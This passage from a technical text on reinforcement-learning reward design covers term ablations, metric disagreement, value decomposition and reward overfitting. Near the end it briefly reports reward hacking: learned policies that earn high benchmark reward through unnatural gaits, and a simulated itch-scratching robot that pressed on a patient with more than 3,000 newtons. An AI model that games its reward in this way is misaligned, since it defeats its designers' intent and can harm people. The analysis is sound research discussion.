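In an earlier invented example, accuracy was 70% without a length penalty, 72% with a weight of 0.1 and 60% with a weight of 0.3. A team that removed the penalty at 0.3 would raise accuracy by 10 points, but would throw away a term that helps at 0.1. If accuracy changes smoothly, it also passes through 70% somewhere between those weights, and removing the penalty there would have no effect. One extra run at a much lower weight is a sensible precaution before dropping a term.

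A tool-use study from June 2026 has a real example. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained models to complete tasks by calling a series of software tools, such as banking or calendar functions. Their reward has five terms:

- **Validity** (weight 0.5) measures whether each call names a real tool, has the required arguments and runs without error.
- **Coverage** (0.5) is the share of the reference solution's steps that the model completed in a valid order.
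- **Tool name** (0.2) is the share of the model's calls that use a tool from the reference solution.
- **Argument values** (0.1) is the share of argument values that agree with the reference, among calls that already match a step.
- **Efficiency** (0.15) is a penalty for calling tools too often.

The efficiency term is there because coverage alone encourages a model to make extra calls in the hope of matching more steps. For $n$ calls and a budget of $B$, it is

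$$-0.5\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,n-B)}{B}.$$

The budget is 1.5 times the number of calls in the reference solution, rounded up, so a task with four reference calls has a budget of six.

Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model for 350 GRPO steps per run, setting a different term to zero in each run. In one more run, they kept all five terms but removed the slack, so the penalty began with the first call beyond the reference number. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench tests conversations with a simulated customer, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning.

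| Training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 25.0 | 76.7 |
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without efficiency | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool name | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| Efficiency without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

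On BFCL, the model trained with slack in the efficiency term scored highest, and the model trained without slack scored 2.6 points lower than the one trained with no efficiency term. A team that had tried only the version without slack would have concluded that penalising extra calls does harm. The paper reports that removing the efficiency penalty lowers the score by about 9 points, summed over the benchmarks, but that figure comes from the run that removed only the slack. Removing the whole term lowered the summed score by less than 6 points.

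### The verdict depends on the metric

The most valuable term differs by benchmark. Removing the tool-name term lowered the BFCL score by 6.0 points, the largest drop on that benchmark from removing a term. Removing the argument term caused the largest drop on τ²-bench, 4.2 points (before rounding), but raised the BFCL score by 1.6. Removing the validity term caused the largest drop on T-Eval, 3.4 points, but raised the τ²-bench score by 2.1.

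A company building a customer-service agent would care most about τ²-bench, so based on these results it would keep the argument term and consider dropping the validity term. A company automating long sequences of calls would do the opposite. Averaging the three benchmarks can settle the choice only for a company that values a point on each equally.

These figures are also too uncertain to rank the terms, because Abdelaziz and colleagues report no repeat runs. In a separate test, they changed only the model that had written the training conversations, and the BFCL score of the same 4-billion-parameter model fell by 6.4 points. They describe those results as within noise. If they are right, the 6.0-point loss from removing the tool-name term could be noise too. Every removal lowered the T-Eval score, and four of the five lowered the BFCL score. This pattern suggests that most of the terms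 help, but one lucky run with the full reward would also produce it.

When metrics disagree, a team can easily choose the one that supports what it already believed. Verma compared several methods for stabilising the training of a larger model. One had the best held-out accuracy at step 40, and another had the highest training reward within 100 steps, by about 67%. The first method had no validation results after step 40, so the two results weren't comparable. He recommends choosing the metric and the number of steps before the runs start, and prioritising a held-out metric over the training reward.

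### Reporting removals that didn't finish

Ablations take a lot of compute, so some never finish. Verma published his, including unfinished ones, and graded how strong a claim each one supports. All of them concern the search agent with five reward terms. Clip-Cov, which limits certain updates, is part of the training algorithm rather than the reward.

| Change | Progress | Result | Verma's grade |
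|---|---|---|---|
| All four side terms removed | Stopped at about step 600 | Redundant searches, then collapse | Strong |
| Correctness gate removed | Done | No collapse, but performance declined | Strong |
| Clip-Cov switched off | Done | No collapse, but erratic, and worse on questions needing several searches | Strong |
| Adaptive gate replaced by a fixed one | Done | Rated the worst of these four | Strong |
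| Grounding removed | Out of memory at about step 618 | Grounding "appears essential" | Moderate |
| Search-cost penalty removed | Paused at about step 250 | Not enough for a conclusion | Weak or pending |
| Repeated-search penalty removed | Queued | None | Pending |

This format is worth copying because it makes the gaps easy to see. None of the runs that removed a single term finished, and the penalty for malformed calls isn't on the list. The collapse came from removing all four side terms together, so we can't tell from it which ones the agent needed. In a later chapter, Verma nevertheless credits the search-cost penalty with preventing redundant searches, which is a stronger claim than his own grade for that term supports.

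Some of the grades also look generous. Verma's table lists no repeat runs, and he argues elsewhere that a single run can't support a claim about a small gain from reinforcement learning. A modest decline is therefore probably too small to be graded "strong", though a collapse is large enough.

### Value decomposition, a cheaper diagnostic

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way to learn about every term from a single training run. Like Juozapaitis and colleagues, they learn a separate Q-value $Q_i$ for each term, so the total for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is

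$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a).$$

MacGlashan and colleagues extend the idea to continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, and add a measure of how strongly each term affects the agent's choice. They call it *influence*. It compares the direction in which the critic would adjust the action with and without the term:

$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert \nabla_a Q - \nabla_a Q_{\neg i}\rVert = \lambda\,|w_i|\,\lVert\nabla_a Q_i\rVert.$$

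Here $Q_{\neg i}$ is the total without term $i$, and $\lambda$ is a step size. The second equality isn't in the paper but follows because the two totals differ only by $w_iQ_i$. Influence therefore measures how steeply the term's predicted value changes around the chosen action. A term that adds 100 points whatever the agent does has no influence, just as giving every rollout the same score has no effect under GRPO.

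Influence and ablation can give different results because influence describes what is affecting the policy now, while an ablation measures what training would produce without the term. For example, two identical penalties have equal and clearly visible influence, but removing either one might change nothing. Influence is still useful for deciding which ablations to run. In a simulated moon landing, several terms never had much influence during training, and MacGlashan and colleagues suggest these may be unnecessary or need attention.

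The separate predictions exposed a design fault in the same simulator. After touchdown, the predicted value of every term went flat, which was correct for most terms but wrong for the landing reward. The simulator waits many steps before giving that reward, and the agent's observations don't change in the meantime, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the reward would come. The predictions became much better when the observations included how long the craft had been motionless. Ablating the landing reward wouldn't have revealed this, because the fault was in what the agent could observe.

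In another simulation, a two-legged robot had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the robot tended to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty at 1% of its full weight and gradually raised it to 100%, which increased early forward progress across ten trials.

Predicting each term separately is harder than predicting the total, and a simple version of the method performed clearly worse than the algorithm it was based on. After two corrections, it matched that algorithm overall on eight simulated control tasks. The predictions can still be wrong, and they apply only to the current policy, so a designer can't use them to determine what would happen after retraining with other weights.

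It is unclear whether anyone has applied this method to a language model. GRPO has no critic to split, and PPO's critic usually predicts the value of the text so far, not of each possible next token. A team could give PPO's critic one output per reward term and get a separate advantage for each, but this would not provide the influence measure. Tokens are also discrete, so there is no gradient with respect to the action. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing probability distributions instead, but they studied only continuous actions. Under GRPO, the closest substitute is the advantage share, which also needs only one run.

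### Fitting the reward to one setup

A team that repeatedly removes a term, retunes the weights and checks the score may end up with a reward that works only with its own algorithm and settings. When Knox and colleagues documented trial-and-error reward design in 2021, they knew of no research on its consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues then studied those consequences directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

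Booth and colleagues ran their test in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The objective is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions, ten times each, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the objective over the course of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the functions again.

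The rankings were almost unrelated. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that only about 53.5% of pairs are in the same order in both rankings. With 107 rewards and four learning algorithms, τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

The discount factor is a slightly unfair test, because changing it can change which policy is best for a given reward. The learning rate is a better comparison for an audit, and its result was nearly as bad. But this is one toy task, and the rankings also favor fast learning, so a language model's reward may transfer better.

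Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task in an hour. Of the submitted rewards, 53% made the wrong behaviour optimal in at least one layout of the grid. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' definition, meaning that they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. That definition is loose, because someone who discarded three rewards had nine chances to meet it. The test also didn't use the algorithm settings that the person had chosen.

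An ablation can overstate a term's value if the weights were tuned with all the terms present. If a team reaches 72% with those weights and 69% after removing one term, the loss may only mean that the other weights suited the old combination, and retuning them might recover all 3 points. A fair comparison gives both versions the same amount of tuning. In *Synthesize and Reward*, the argument term had a weight of 0.1, the value at which the team had seen gains on the three benchmarks, and the ablation used those same benchmarks.

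The most direct safeguard is to repeat the final comparison in a setting that played no part in the tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) does this for systems in which a language model writes reward code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. The researchers tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped across methods and tasks. They then built an improved system by trying 24 configurations on four robot tasks. It still outperformed the original system when they excluded those four tasks, and when they excluded all seven tasks used at any point in development.

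The question-answering company could similarly train a model with each of its last two candidate rewards, using a different learning rate or base model. If the two rewards swap ranks, the choice between them depended on the original setup.

Some safeguards don't depend on the training algorithm. The coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues compares a reward with a person's rankings of finished rollouts, so choosing a reward with it can't tailor that reward to a particular learning rate. The coefficient can still mislead if the rankings don't reflect what the person wants. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach of treating a written reward as evidence about the goal rather than a full statement of it.

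New tasks and settings don't help if the metric itself is wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine learned policies for walking or crawling earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the two researchers who rated them found all nine unnatural. Another policy, for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, scored well on the benchmark even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.
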